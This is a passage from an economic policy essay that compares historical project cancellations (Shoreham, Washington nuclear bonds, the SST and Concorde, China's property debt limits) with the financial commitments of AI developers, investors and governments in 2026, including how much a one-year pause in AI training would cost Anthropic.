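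The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) continued with its Shoreham nuclear plant because its managers expected to get a full licence and thought further delay would only raise the cost. In August 1985 it ran the reactor at up to 5% of full power, which made parts of the plant radioactive and so more expensive to dismantle. The share of local residents who opposed the plant rose from 43% in 1981 to 74% in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident.

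Federal regulators dropped the requirement for local cooperation in 1987, and in April 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed Shoreham for full power after deciding that LILCO could run it safely. By then LILCO had agreed to give the plant up. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* reported that under the first version of the deal, in May 1988, the company would hand the plant to the state for $1 and get price rises of 5% in each of the next three years. LILCO and the state settled the final terms in February 1989.

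LILCO's debts probably made it easier to persuade. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *LILCO* calculates that the company needed $575 million in 1989 for maturing debts and new investment, while its operations brought in only $235 million a year. It faced bankruptcy unless the state let it charge more. A company with enough cash could have waited for its licence and fought the state in court, but LILCO needed the price rises straight away.

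Shareholders bore $1.4 billion of the construction cost, because state regulators had ruled in 1985 that bad management had wasted that much. They also received no dividends for five years. Customers had to pay the other $4.2 billion over 40 years, plus $965 million for closing the plant, including property taxes. In 1994, Shoreham accounted for 32% of the average household's electricity bill, or $424. The settlement also let LILCO earn a return on the closed plant, as if it were still a useful asset. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Financial News* (1995) estimated that customers would pay $14 billion in total, including $10 billion for this return.

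New York State's reason for stopping the Shoreham nuclear plant was fear of an accident. But the plant's high cost had already turned many customers against its owner, LILCO, and weak demand for electricity made the plant easier to give up. In the early 1990s, LILCO and the state's energy office both expected Long Island to need no new generating capacity until 2005. Governor Cuomo would have had a much harder choice if closing Shoreham had meant blackouts.

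The settlement also relied on a monopoly's ability to charge customers for a plant that never opened, since they could not switch to another supplier. An AI developer with rivals could not do this. A government that wanted to provide similar compensation to an AI developer would probably have to use taxpayers' money, and taxpayers would notice that sooner than a surcharge spread over 40 years.

### Washington's lenders walk away

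The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency in the state of Washington, set out to build five reactors for the utilities of the Pacific Northwest but ran out of money before finishing them all. It paid for the last two, Projects 4 and 5, by selling bonds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions in Washington* (1988) describes how this led to the largest municipal bond default in US history.

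By March 1981 the agency had borrowed $2.25 billion, its original estimate for both plants, and had completed 16% of one and 11% of the other. Two months later it raised its estimate to almost $12 billion. Meanwhile, each new forecast of the region's electricity demand was lower than the last, and actual demand was lower still. An owner who ignored sunk costs would also have stopped, because finishing the plants would have cost nearly $10 billion more and the region might not have needed the power.

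Such an owner might have stopped sooner. In 1980 the agency adopted budgets that, by its own analysis, it had only a 20% chance of meeting. That November its staff estimated that all five plants would cost $4.4 billion more than planned. The managing director rejected this figure in favour of a $1.38 billion increase, and investors never heard about the staff's estimate. The agency kept its budgets tight because it feared that larger budgets would encourage more spending.

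Some lenders also had a reason to keep lending. Investment trusts, which sold small stakes to individuals, came to hold about a quarter of the bonds. In late 1979 the sponsor of one trust considered stopping its purchases. An employee pointed out that other investors might notice if the biggest buyers withdrew, and that the financing programme could collapse. The sponsor kept buying, trusting in the utilities' promise to pay. A large investor in AI could be in the same position, since refusing to fund a new data centre might reduce the value of those it had already funded.

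The utilities that were due to buy the power also had doubts. In October 1980 their committee asked for a study of slowing or ending construction, and its members recognised that investors must not find out. The press learned of the study, but the agency never told investors that its own customers had requested it. A developer that has to borrow every few months may find it risky even to discuss a pause.

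In May 1981, the banks selling the bonds told the agency that they could not sell more unless the utilities started paying half of the interest. The utilities refused. The agency suspended construction and abandoned both plants in January 1982. Cost, weak demand and the lack of new loans stopped these two plants, though safety rules had added to the cost of building reactors everywhere.

The agency had take-or-pay contracts with 88 utilities, which required them to pay even if the plants were never finished. In June 1983 the state's Supreme Court ruled that many of these utilities had no legal power to sign such contracts, and later rulings released the others. The loss therefore fell on the bondholders, who recovered some of it through lawsuits. An AI developer could not expect a court to cancel its computing contracts for the same reason, because the ruling concerned the limited powers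 of public bodies.

The supply system's other three plants had safer finances because a federal agency, the Bonneville Power Administration, had agreed to cover $6.2 billion of their bonds. The system still finished only one and mothballed the other two. Bonneville kept paying the bondholders and its electricity customers bore the cost, so the contracts protected investors but did not ensure that the plants were built.

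### Two supersonic airliners

In 1963 President Kennedy announced a supersonic airliner to compete with the Anglo-French Concorde, and the American government paid most of the development costs. Boeing's design would have carried 250 to 300 passengers at nearly three times the speed of sound. Airlines reserved more than 100, but many in the industry doubted that the plane could make money. Campaigners objected to the sonic booms, and some scientists warned that the exhaust could damage the ozone layer.

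In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to stop funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, the Senate by 51 votes to 46. Taxpayers lost about $1 billion, less than 0.1% of that year's GDP. Boeing, the unions and the senators from Boeing's home state had all fought for the money. By Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with a shared interest organise more easily than large ones, they should have won, but campaigners had spent four years organising the public.

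Two months later the House of Representatives narrowly voted to revive the project. Boeing had already begun breaking up its teams, and its chairman said that restarting would cost another $500 million to $1 billion. The Senate refused. The stop had become expensive to reverse within weeks, and further construction would likewise have made a later stop more expensive. The stop has lasted 55 years. NASA studied another supersonic airliner in the 1990s but never built one.

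Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner even though foreign rivals were ahead. Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 had both flown, and the Nixon administration warned that America would lose its lead in aviation. But the United States could limit what those rivals gained, because regulators were already planning to ban supersonic airliners from flying over American land at speeds that caused booms. That would take away much of the market for any such aircraft. A country that slows its own AI development has no comparable way to make its rivals' models less useful.

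In 1964, Harold Wilson's new Labour government decided that Concorde was too expensive and tried to leave the project. The treaty Britain had signed with France two years earlier contained no right to withdraw, an omission Britain had wanted because it feared that the French would pull out. The government's lawyers warned that France could sue at the International Court of Justice. Wilson later wrote that the court would almost certainly have made Britain pay half of the cost anyway, in which case leaving would have saved nothing and left Britain without an aircraft.

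This decision is a poor example of the sunk cost fallacy, which biologists and economists sometimes call the *Concorde fallacy*. Wilson's government had spent fairly little by 1964 and was mainly worried about a future payment. The later years may be a better example. Development costs rose from an estimate of roughly £150 million in 1962 to more than £1 billion by the mid-1970s, partly because of inflation, while airlines cancelled their options to buy.

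The two projects differed in more than the treaty. When Congress voted, Boeing was still building its prototypes, whereas Concorde had been flying for two years. Members of Congress also had to approve the money in open votes every year, while British and French ministers could mostly decide in private. Later British governments considered cancelling too, but by then they were also worried about jobs and relations with France. The treaty therefore explains the 1964 decision much better than those of the 1970s.

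British Airways and Air France, both state-owned when service began in 1976, were the only airlines to buy Concorde. They flew it until 2003, and taxpayers in the two countries paid nearly all of the development cost. The United States lost little by leaving supersonic airliners to Britain and France, though Congress could not have known that in 1971.

The treaty penalised a country for withdrawing on its own, but the two governments could have ended the project together at any time without owing each other anything. An agreement to slow AI could instead penalise any country that resumed full speed without the others' consent. Governments that sign long agreements to build AI infrastructure together could also end up in Britain's position in 1964, facing a penalty for withdrawing alone.

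### China's three red lines

The nuclear plants and airliners were small relative to their national economies, except perhaps in Austria. In China, by common estimates, property construction and related activity made up about a quarter of the economy, and homes made up most of household wealth. Even so, the government restrained the property boom in August 2020.

It set three limits for large property developers, known as the *three red lines*:

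- A developer's liabilities, leaving out advance payments from buyers, could be at most 70% of its assets.
- Its debt, after subtracting cash, could not exceed its shareholders' equity.
- Its cash had to cover its short-term debt.

A developer that crossed none of the three lines could increase its debt by up to 15% a year. The limit fell by five percentage points for each line crossed, so a developer that crossed all three could not increase its debt at all.

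Evergrande, one of the largest developers, had exceeded all three of the Chinese government's debt limits for developers. At the end of 2020 it had assets of 2.3 trillion yuan. Its liabilities, including advance payments, were 1.95 trillion yuan, or 85% of its assets. A 15% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its shareholders. It had depended on new loans and on selling flats before building them, and it defaulted in 2021. A Hong Kong court ordered its liquidation in January 2024.

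The government meant only to reduce debt, but construction collapsed. According to official figures, sales of new property fell from 18.2 trillion yuan in 2021 to 9.7 trillion in 2024, and developers started about 60% less floor space. Local governments had relied on selling land to developers, and their income from it fell from 8.7 trillion yuan to 4.9 trillion. Lenders and suppliers went unpaid, and home prices fell across the country. Many families were paying mortgages on flats that nobody was building. In 2022, buyers at an Evergrande project in Jingdezhen threatened to stop paying unless work resumed, and buyers at hundreds of other projects followed.

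The red lines were only one cause of this. China had built too many homes in many cities, its population was starting to shrink, and pandemic lockdowns hurt sales in 2022. Some developers would probably have failed within a few years anyway. But the limits cut off credit to the weakest developers all at once, and buyers then lost confidence in the stronger ones. Country Garden had crossed only one of the red lines, and it defaulted in 2023.

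Farhi and Tirole's model of collective moral hazard suggests that a government will abandon a limit when too many companies would fail under it. China's government eased credit for developers from late 2022, but it rescued home buyers more readily than developers. It let Evergrande fail and directed much of its help towards finishing flats that people had already paid for. The boom was over before credit eased, and easier loans did not bring it back.

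China's leaders had unusual advantages in curbing property developers' borrowing. They controlled the main banks, did not have to win elections, and did not risk falling behind another country by building fewer flats. They were still slow to act, and developers kept borrowing heavily for nearly four years after Xi Jinping first said, in 2016, that houses were "for living, not for speculation".

A government could restrain AI in a similar way, by limiting how much developers and data centre owners borrow. It would not have to define a dangerous model or inspect training runs. But the limit would mostly slow the companies with the most debt, which are not necessarily the most dangerous developers. Google, for example, could carry on because it can pay for much of its computing out of profits. The Chinese case also suggests that a limit imposed late in a boom can stop much more than the government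 intended.

### The cases side by side

The table adds the three cases in which booms weakened restraint:

| Case | Source of finance | Who held the losses | Trigger | Foreign rival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwentendorf | Mostly public electricity companies | Customers and taxpayers | Safety fears and party politics | None | Never started; ban still in force |
| Shoreham | Indebted private utility | Mostly customers, some shareholders | Evacuation dispute and state settlement | None | Closed before commercial use |
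| Washington Projects 4 and 5 | Bonds | Bondholders | Rising costs, weak demand, no new loans | None | Abandoned early in construction |
| American supersonic airliner | Mostly federal government | Mostly taxpayers | Doubts about cost, noise and pollution | Concorde and Tu-144 | Cancelled in 1971 |
| Concorde | British and French governments | Taxpayers | Treaty deterred Britain from leaving | American and Soviet airliners | Flew from 1976 to 2003 |
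| Chinese property | Loans, bonds and buyers' advance payments | Buyers, homeowners, lenders, local governments | Limits on debt | None | Building collapsed; government eased credit |
| British railways | Private shareholders | Shareholders | Company lobbying and a flood of bills | None | Parliament weakened its controls |
| Recombinant DNA | Research grants, then private investors | Biotechnology shareholders, after the main changes | Reassuring tests and commercial hopes | Foreign laboratories and companies | Seven-month moratorium, then looser rules |
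| American internet | Mostly private investors | Shareholders | Expected growth | Foreign encryption companies | Light regulation; looser export controls |

These cases are hand-picked. They are well documented, and most are famous for how they ended, so counting the stops can't tell us how often heavy investment prevents one or how likely a stop is in AI. But a single finished plant that never opened is enough to disprove the claim that heavy investment makes a stop impossible. The cases can also show how a stop happened and what people did about the losses.

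The most obvious reason to doubt that AI would follow the projects that stopped is that only the American airliner had foreign rivals, and they were selling a product that few airlines wanted. The losses were also easier to impose than they would be in AI, because Long Island's customers could not switch supplier and Washington's bondholders had no say in whether construction continued.

In most of these cases, expectations had fallen before the stop. In the 1950s the head of America's nuclear programme imagined electricity "too cheap to meter", but by the 1980s Shoreham's customers were paying some of the highest prices in the country. Washington State's forecasts of electricity demand were shrinking, and airlines were losing interest in supersonic flight. Austria was an exception, because its government and electricity companies still wanted their reactor when voters rejected it in 1978.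 The biologists of 1974 were the only developers who chose to stop while they still expected great things from their work, and they had almost no money at stake.

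## What companies, households and governments had staked on AI by late 2026

Unlike the biologists of 1974, AI developers have a great deal of money at stake. By November 2026, Anthropic alone had promised to pay $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. It had not yet spent most of that money, and many of the other largest sums quoted for AI were also mostly unspent. How much these sums discourage a slowdown depends on when they fall due, who can cancel them, and who would bear the loss.

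### The large cloud companies and their suppliers

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on buildings and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the year, as Myers West told the Senate that June. In 2025, American companies could still cover nearly all their investment from current cash flow, according to *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, a briefing by the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute.

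Borrowing then grew quickly. Big technology companies issued $121 billion of new debt in 2025. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that the largest cloud companies would issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made trouble in one area more likely to spread. Analysts at Morgan Stanley expected large technology companies to spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash.

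| Sum | What it is | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| About $700 billion | Four cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 | Mostly spent by the end of the year |
| Over $300 billion | Largest cloud companies' bonds in 2026 | Owed to lenders |
| $500 billion | Planned rise in cloud companies' capital spending above the 2026 level | A plan they can change |
| Over $1 trillion | OpenAI's deals with suppliers | A mixture of contracts and looser agreements |
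| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's purchases and leases | Contracts, mostly not yet due |

Adding these amounts together would count the same money several times. For example, when Anthropic promises to pay Google, Google may sell bonds to build the data centre, so the promised payments, the bonds and the construction cost all relate to the same project.

Some of the debt is owed by *special-purpose vehicles*, separate companies each set up to own one project. The vehicle borrows to build a data centre, then rents the building to a cloud company, whose own accounts don't show the loan. In October 2025, for example, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a $27 billion venture to build a data centre in Louisiana. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of it. Meta's first lease runs for only four years, but if Meta leaves during the first 16 years, it may have to compensate the venture for a fall in the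 site's value, up to a cap. Leaving would therefore cost Meta less than if it had borrowed the whole sum itself, and the venture's investors would bear more of the loss.

Suppliers also finance their customers. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would install Nvidia's systems. AMD, another chipmaker, agreed to let OpenAI acquire up to 10% of AMD's shares as part of a chip deal. A supplier that invests in its customer has two reasons to dislike a slowdown, which would reduce both its sales and the value of its stake. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) quotes an estimate that Nvidia alone accounted for about $700 billion of corporate commitments by December 2026.

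OpenAI's spending commitments were harder to assess than Anthropic's because OpenAI had not yet published a prospectus. Myers West lists commitments of $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft, $38 billion to Amazon and $22 billion to the data centre company CoreWeave, a total of $610 billion. Agreements with chipmakers bring the total above $1 trillion, but some of those were letters of intent. Some investors had begun buying insurance against defaults on AI debt. Like a guarantee, this insurance gives them less reason to watch what OpenAI does.

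A slowdown would do more damage if the losses fell on lenders. The EPI briefing compares the dot-com crash, which mostly made shareholders poorer, with the crash of 2008, when unpaid debts brought down one lender after another. It finds little sign of a danger like that of 2008 in data up to 2025. The Bank of England's warning suggests the danger had grown a year later.

### What Anthropic owes and when

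Anthropic's first public prospectus, on 26 October 2026, showed at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to about $750 billion including chip leases. An amendment on 2 November gave a fuller total of $895.4 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a second amendment, on 10 November, raised it to $900.9 billion. These totals cover different sets of contracts, so Anthropic's commitments did not nearly double in two weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments outside the total.

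The payments are spread very unevenly:

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic owes about 31% of the earlier total to three cloud companies. Under the terms reported by Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and must pay the difference if it uses less. It must also spend $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033, but it can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver. Anthropic's computing contracts with SpaceX can be ended on only 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*.

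The suppliers also have a lot at stake. Anthropic's minimum payments make up about 19% of Amazon's contracted future cloud revenue. If Anthropic could not pay, Amazon would have reason to renegotiate rather than push it into bankruptcy.

Anthropic's customers have promised it far less. At the end of September they had contracts for $13.8 billion of future purchases, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. That would cover about a fifth of Anthropic's payments for computing over the next year. The five largest customers provide a quarter of revenue, and many customers are free to leave.

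In December 2025 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic planned its computing capacity around a pessimistic forecast, near the tenth percentile of the growth it thought possible. Anthropic has signed many of its largest contracts since then, but if it still plans this way, it should be able to pay its bills even if demand grows much more slowly than it expects. It could then also afford a slowdown in AI development that cost it no more revenue than such weak demand would.

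Anthropic has few sunk costs compared with its future obligations. Mowshowitz counted $141 billion raised from investors, of which $131 billion was still on hand. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that its debts were only $6.2 billion. The earlier risk-shifting model depended on debt minus cash, and by that measure Anthropic has no reason to gamble with its lenders' money. Its computing contracts constrain it more than its debt does.

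### How much a one-year pause would save

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, compared with the costs Kahn reported of $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research budget, including salaries, because it exceeds Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure, which was $8.945 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If all of the $2.4 billion went on computing, about $6.5 billion, or 73% of computing and infrastructure spending, remained for research and other uses. Kahn's figures imply a research share of 80%.

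Training took a smaller share of Anthropic's computing spending in 2025. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers, which puts training at 60% of the two combined. A training pause might therefore end the current use of 60–73% of the company's computing, though the share would be lower if safety research continued.

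The pause would save much less than that, because most of the contracts would keep running. The clearest saving would come from the computing that Anthropic rents on short-term deals, on which it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter. This computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year contracts, according to the amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Research and other uses took perhaps $6–7 billion of the quarter's $9.9 billion computing bill. Without training, Anthropic could have let the short-term deals lapse and served its customers from its multi-year contracts, cutting the bill by about half.

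Anthropic is currently paying extra for short-term computing that it could give up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity. This is a sensible way to cut costs, but it will make a later pause more expensive.

### Whether Anthropic could afford it

Suppose Anthropic had stopped training at the end of September 2026 and still had to pay all $70.7 billion due over the next year. This slightly overstates the bill, since the company could let some contracts lapse. Its other costs in the third quarter, excluding a $2 billion non-cash charge for donations, were about $5.7 billion, or $23 billion a year. It would need about $93 billion in the first year and, if the later payments were spread evenly, about $140 billion in the second.

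At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. In November it sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), which brought in about $79 billion before fees. This table shows how much of the combined $211 billion would be left:

| Revenue during the pause | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third quarter's rate ($68 billion a year) | $186 billion | $114 billion |
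| Falls by half | $152 billion | $46 billion |
| Falls to nothing | $118 billion | $22 billion short |

Anthropic could survive a one-year pause without selling any shares, even if every customer left on the first day, and would finish the year with about $39 billion. If revenue held steady, it could sustain a pause into a fourth year. Its contracts therefore don't prevent a short pause, but they would make a long one dangerous if the company lost many of its customers.

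Ortutay warns that Anthropic will probably run through its cash quickly unless it raises more. The warning is based on the company carrying out its spending plans, but in a pause it could stop signing new contracts. The calculation also overstates the cost of a pause by counting staff pay in shares as cash. But payments may rise faster in the second year than an even spread implies, and the table leaves out taxes and the $150–175 billion outside the stated total.

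Anthropic's shareholders would have more reason to object to a pause than its treasurer would. At $83 a share, the company was worth $1.5 trillion, or about 22 times its yearly revenue at the third quarter's rate, so investors were paying mainly for future growth. A pause could wipe out much of that value while leaving the company able to pay its bills. Many of its staff also hold a large part of their wealth in its shares.

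### Whether customers could use the spare computing

In the third quarter, customers used perhaps $2.7–3.9 billion of Anthropic's computing. Over the following year, Anthropic has to pay for an average of about $17.7 billion of computing a quarter. To use it all, customers would have to use 4.5 to 6.6 times as much as they did in the third quarter. Revenue grew by 47% that quarter. If usage kept growing at that rate, customers would use all the computing in 12 to 15 months, but at 10% a quarter it would take four or five years.

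Usage would probably grow more slowly during a pause because some customers want each new model. Sacra notes that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and easily move work between them when a new release changes which is better. If only Anthropic paused, it might lose customers just when it needed more.

But Anthropic could break even with much of its computing idle, provided its existing customers stayed and spent somewhat more. Revenue would cover the $93 billion of first-year costs if it averaged 38% more than in the third quarter. In the second year, revenue would have to be about twice the third quarter's rate.

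A developer that paused alone could also sublet its computing capacity. It could probably find renters, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025 and that all the frontier developers together had less than half of the supply. A joint pause would lower the rent they could charge, but it would also make them much less likely to lose customers to each other. The second effect looks more important for Anthropic, because it earned nearly seven dollars in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of the year.

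### Shares and household spending

About 58% of American families owned shares in 2022, directly or through funds and pensions, according to the Federal Reserve's *Survey of Consumer Finances*. The richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of these shares by value. EPI estimates that households' shares are worth about $40 trillion. Technology companies make up a third to a half of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, depending on which ones count as technology. If households hold the same mix, they have $13–20 trillion in technology shares.

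People tend to spend more when their shares rise in value, even if they don't sell any. Economists call this the *wealth effect*. Bigot and Espic (2026), writing for the Banque de France, estimated that Americans spend an extra 2.7 cents a year for each extra dollar of shares. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) reports that they attributed about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025 to rising share prices.

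EPI uses a lower figure of 2 cents of spending per dollar of wealth. If share prices fell by a quarter, which would bring them close to their usual ratio to profits, households would lose $10 trillion and cut their spending by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP (at 2.7 cents, $270 billion, or nearly 0.9%). EPI calls this a heavy drag on growth but thinks it would not push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. Relative to the economy, the loss of wealth would be about half that of 2006–2009, and much of that earlier loss was in housing, which affects spending two or three times as strongly as shares do.

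A slowdown in AI would presumably hit technology shares hardest. If they fell by 30% and other shares didn't change, households would lose $4–6 trillion. If households cut their annual spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $108–162 billion less a year, or 0.35–0.5% of GDP. A government would notice a drop in spending of that size, but it could offset much of it by cutting interest rates or taxes.

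### Whether people are borrowing against abundance

Households that expected to be far richer soon would have a good reason to borrow and spend now. If enough of them did, interest rates would rise. In a standard model, the interest rate after inflation is

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra income loses value to them, as in Jones's model. With impatience of 1% a year, *γ* of 1 and expected growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 10%, it would be 11%.

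In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2024) used this reasoning to test whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. They found that interest rates have tended to be higher where people expected faster growth. They pointed out that fear of extinction would also raise rates, because people who expect to die have little reason to save. Low long-term rates are therefore evidence that investors expect neither outcome soon.

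In 2025, the American government paid roughly 2.5% above inflation to borrow for 30 years, which is hard to square with a general belief in imminent abundance. But the test cannot detect a belief that abundance is merely possible. Suppose investors think that growth may jump from 2% to 10% in ten years' time and then stay there. Under the assumptions above, the 30-year rate would be:

| Chance that growth jumps | 30-year interest rate after inflation |
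|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 6.4% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

The interest rate rises slowly at first because bonds are most useful to people if the boom never comes. Someone who gives abundance a 20% chance still has to save for the 80% chance that it doesn't arrive. Many other things can move the rate by half a percentage point, so investors could take AI very seriously without any clear sign of it in the bond market.

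*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how interest rates changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term rates tended to fall and stay lower for weeks, whereas they would be expected to rise if each release had made investors more confident of abundance. But with so few releases, other news could have had a large influence on the results.

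People may respond to expected abundance by saving more. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which AI takes over human work and the income from that work goes to households in proportion to their existing wealth. Households therefore compete to own capital before this happens. Lenders give up the chance to hold that capital, so they charge much more interest. One-year rates reach 10–16% in the model, compared with about 3% without this competition. Actual rates in 2025 were far below that, so few people seem to have been acting on this expectation.

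Borrowing became more expensive in 2026, which Ortutay attributes partly to fears of inflation and partly to how much money AI companies needed. Both could raise interest rates even if households weren't borrowing against future riches, so a further rise would be weak evidence that they were. Evidence so far suggests that households have staked their savings on AI much more than they have staked their future incomes. If share prices fell, savers who had also borrowed against their shares could lose their homes, and they would probably fight a slowdown harder than those who would lose only savings.

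### How much of America's growth comes from AI

Estimates of AI's contribution to the American economy differ partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| EPI | Extra growth from AI-related investment in early 2025, before removing imports | 0.35 percentage points |
| EPI | Growth from AI investment and share-driven spending together | Over 1 percentage point |
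| Furman | Total effect of building data centres on the level of GDP so far | About 0.3% |
| Furman | The same, plus the effect of the stock market boom | About 0.6% |

Imports are the biggest complication. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $6 billion of that goes on foreign chips and servers, the project adds only $4 billion to American GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman says most of the money goes on imports. According to the EPI briefing, a third or more of the equipment could be foreign. Taking a third off the briefing's 0.35 points leaves about 0.23. According to Econbrowser, a blog by the economist Menzie Chinn and others, imports of computers and chips cancel out much of the investment.

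The estimates also use different baselines. Companies bought computers and software before the AI boom, and EPI found that this spending added 0.4 percentage points to growth in an average year between 2007 and 2019. In the first half of 2025, it added 0.76 points. Attributing all 0.76 points to AI gives an estimate about twice as large as counting only the increase.

Furman's figures are for the level of GDP, whereas EPI's are for yearly growth. A boom that made the economy 0.3% larger over two years would have added only 0.15 points a year to growth. A later EPI post, *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, gives the figure of over 1 point and says that the wealth effect matters more than the investment. Bigot and Espic's estimate supports a large wealth effect. Consumption is about two-thirds of the American economy, so half of consumption's 2% growth adds nearly 0.7 points to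 GDP growth. But that counts the rise in all share prices. If AI caused half of that rise, its contribution would be about 0.35 points, much closer to Furman's.

Furman's lower figures are better for estimating what building data centres has added, because they account for imports directly. EPI's higher figure is more useful for judging what could disappear in a crash, because investors would sell more than AI shares. Neither supports the claim that AI is the only thing keeping America out of recession, which EPI rejected for 2025.

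A slowdown in AI investment could reduce economic growth even if nobody spent less. If companies invest $400 billion one year and $700 billion the next, the increase adds $300 billion to demand, before subtracting imports. If they invest $700 billion again the year after, their investment adds nothing to growth. A government that agreed to hold AI investment steady would therefore have to explain weaker growth even if nobody lost their job.

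Chinn considered what would happen if the AI boom reversed. Lower investment might do little to American GDP because so much of the equipment is imported, and most of the harm would come through share prices. A $3 trillion fall in household wealth, roughly Chinn's example, would cut spending by about $81 billion, or a quarter of 1% of GDP. Consumption had grown by 2.5% over the previous year, so this alone would not cause a recession. A disorderly crash could do more harm by making people and companies afraid to spend.

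Most economists in the 30 November 2026 FT-Booth survey, run by the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's business school, expected no recession soon. The most common forecast was that the next one would start in 2029 or later, with a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause. A government might take the risk of a collapse as a reason not to slow AI. The same risk could also support slowing down earlier, while there is less investment to unwind, because a collapse is more likely if spending rises far beyond what customers will pay for.

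### What governments had at stake

California's income tax revenue depends heavily on a few rich people and their shares. In November 2025 the state's Legislative Analyst's Office attributed a surge in receipts to enthusiasm for AI, which had raised share prices and technology workers' pay, and warned that it might not last. Anthropic's share sale will probably bring the state more tax as staff sell their shares. California would lose some of that revenue if a pause halved Anthropic's share price, and several of the developers the state might want to regulate are based there.

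Some local governments depend on revenue from data centres. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state's legislative auditors, found that data centres provided from under 1% to 31% of revenue in five localities where they were well established. A training pause would not leave these data centres idle if companies used them to run existing models, but it could stop companies from building new ones that councils were counting on.

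States that exempt data centres from sales tax have less tax revenue to lose if companies stop building them. Virginia's exemption cost it $928 million in the 2023 financial year. Texas raised its estimate of the cost of a similar exemption in 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion, as Good Jobs First, a group that monitors subsidies, reported in *Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (2025). At the federal level, a 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, which lowers a data centre owner's tax bill now and raises it later. Stopping construction would therefore bring some federal tax revenue forward.

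National budgets seem to depend only modestly on future gains from AI. In early 2026, the Congressional Budget Office, which produces America's official budget forecasts, assumed that AI would raise productivity slightly. If AI were to make the economy 1% larger in ten years, that would add about $310 billion of output at the economy's current size, and about $53 billion of revenue if the government took 17% of it. This is a small part of the federal deficit, so slowing AI development would not affect the budget much unless the government began to count on far larger gains.

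Governments also own parts of the industry. The United States bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and Taiwan's National Development Fund has long held about 6% of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In December 2025 South Korea launched a fund worth 150 trillion won, roughly $100 billion, for AI, chips and other strategic industries. These stakes give finance ministries a direct interest in chip sales, though the American stake is tiny compared with the federal budget.

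Taiwan and South Korea have much more to lose from an AI slowdown than the United States does, relative to their size, because they produce much of the AI hardware that the United States imports. Taiwan's economy grew by more than 8% in 2025, mainly through exports of AI hardware. Chips made up nearly a quarter of South Korea's exports that year, and its two largest chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply most of the specialised memory in AI systems. If American companies stopped expanding their data centres, Taiwan and South Korea would bear a large part of the fall in spending. An agreement to limit the supply of chips would especially need the cooperation of both governments, but their economies would be among those it hurt most.

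Government incentives for data centres have not always won public support for building them. Texas and Georgia both offer such incentives, but in November 2026 both states elected governors who had promised to stop new construction.

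## What happened when slowing AI was proposed or tried in 2025 and 2026

If the money staked on AI makes a slowdown harder, we would expect people to cite that money whenever somebody proposed a slowdown, and the companies with the most at stake to resist most. Politicians and developers had several chances to respond in these ways between November 2025 and December 2026.

### David Sacks and the bailout debate

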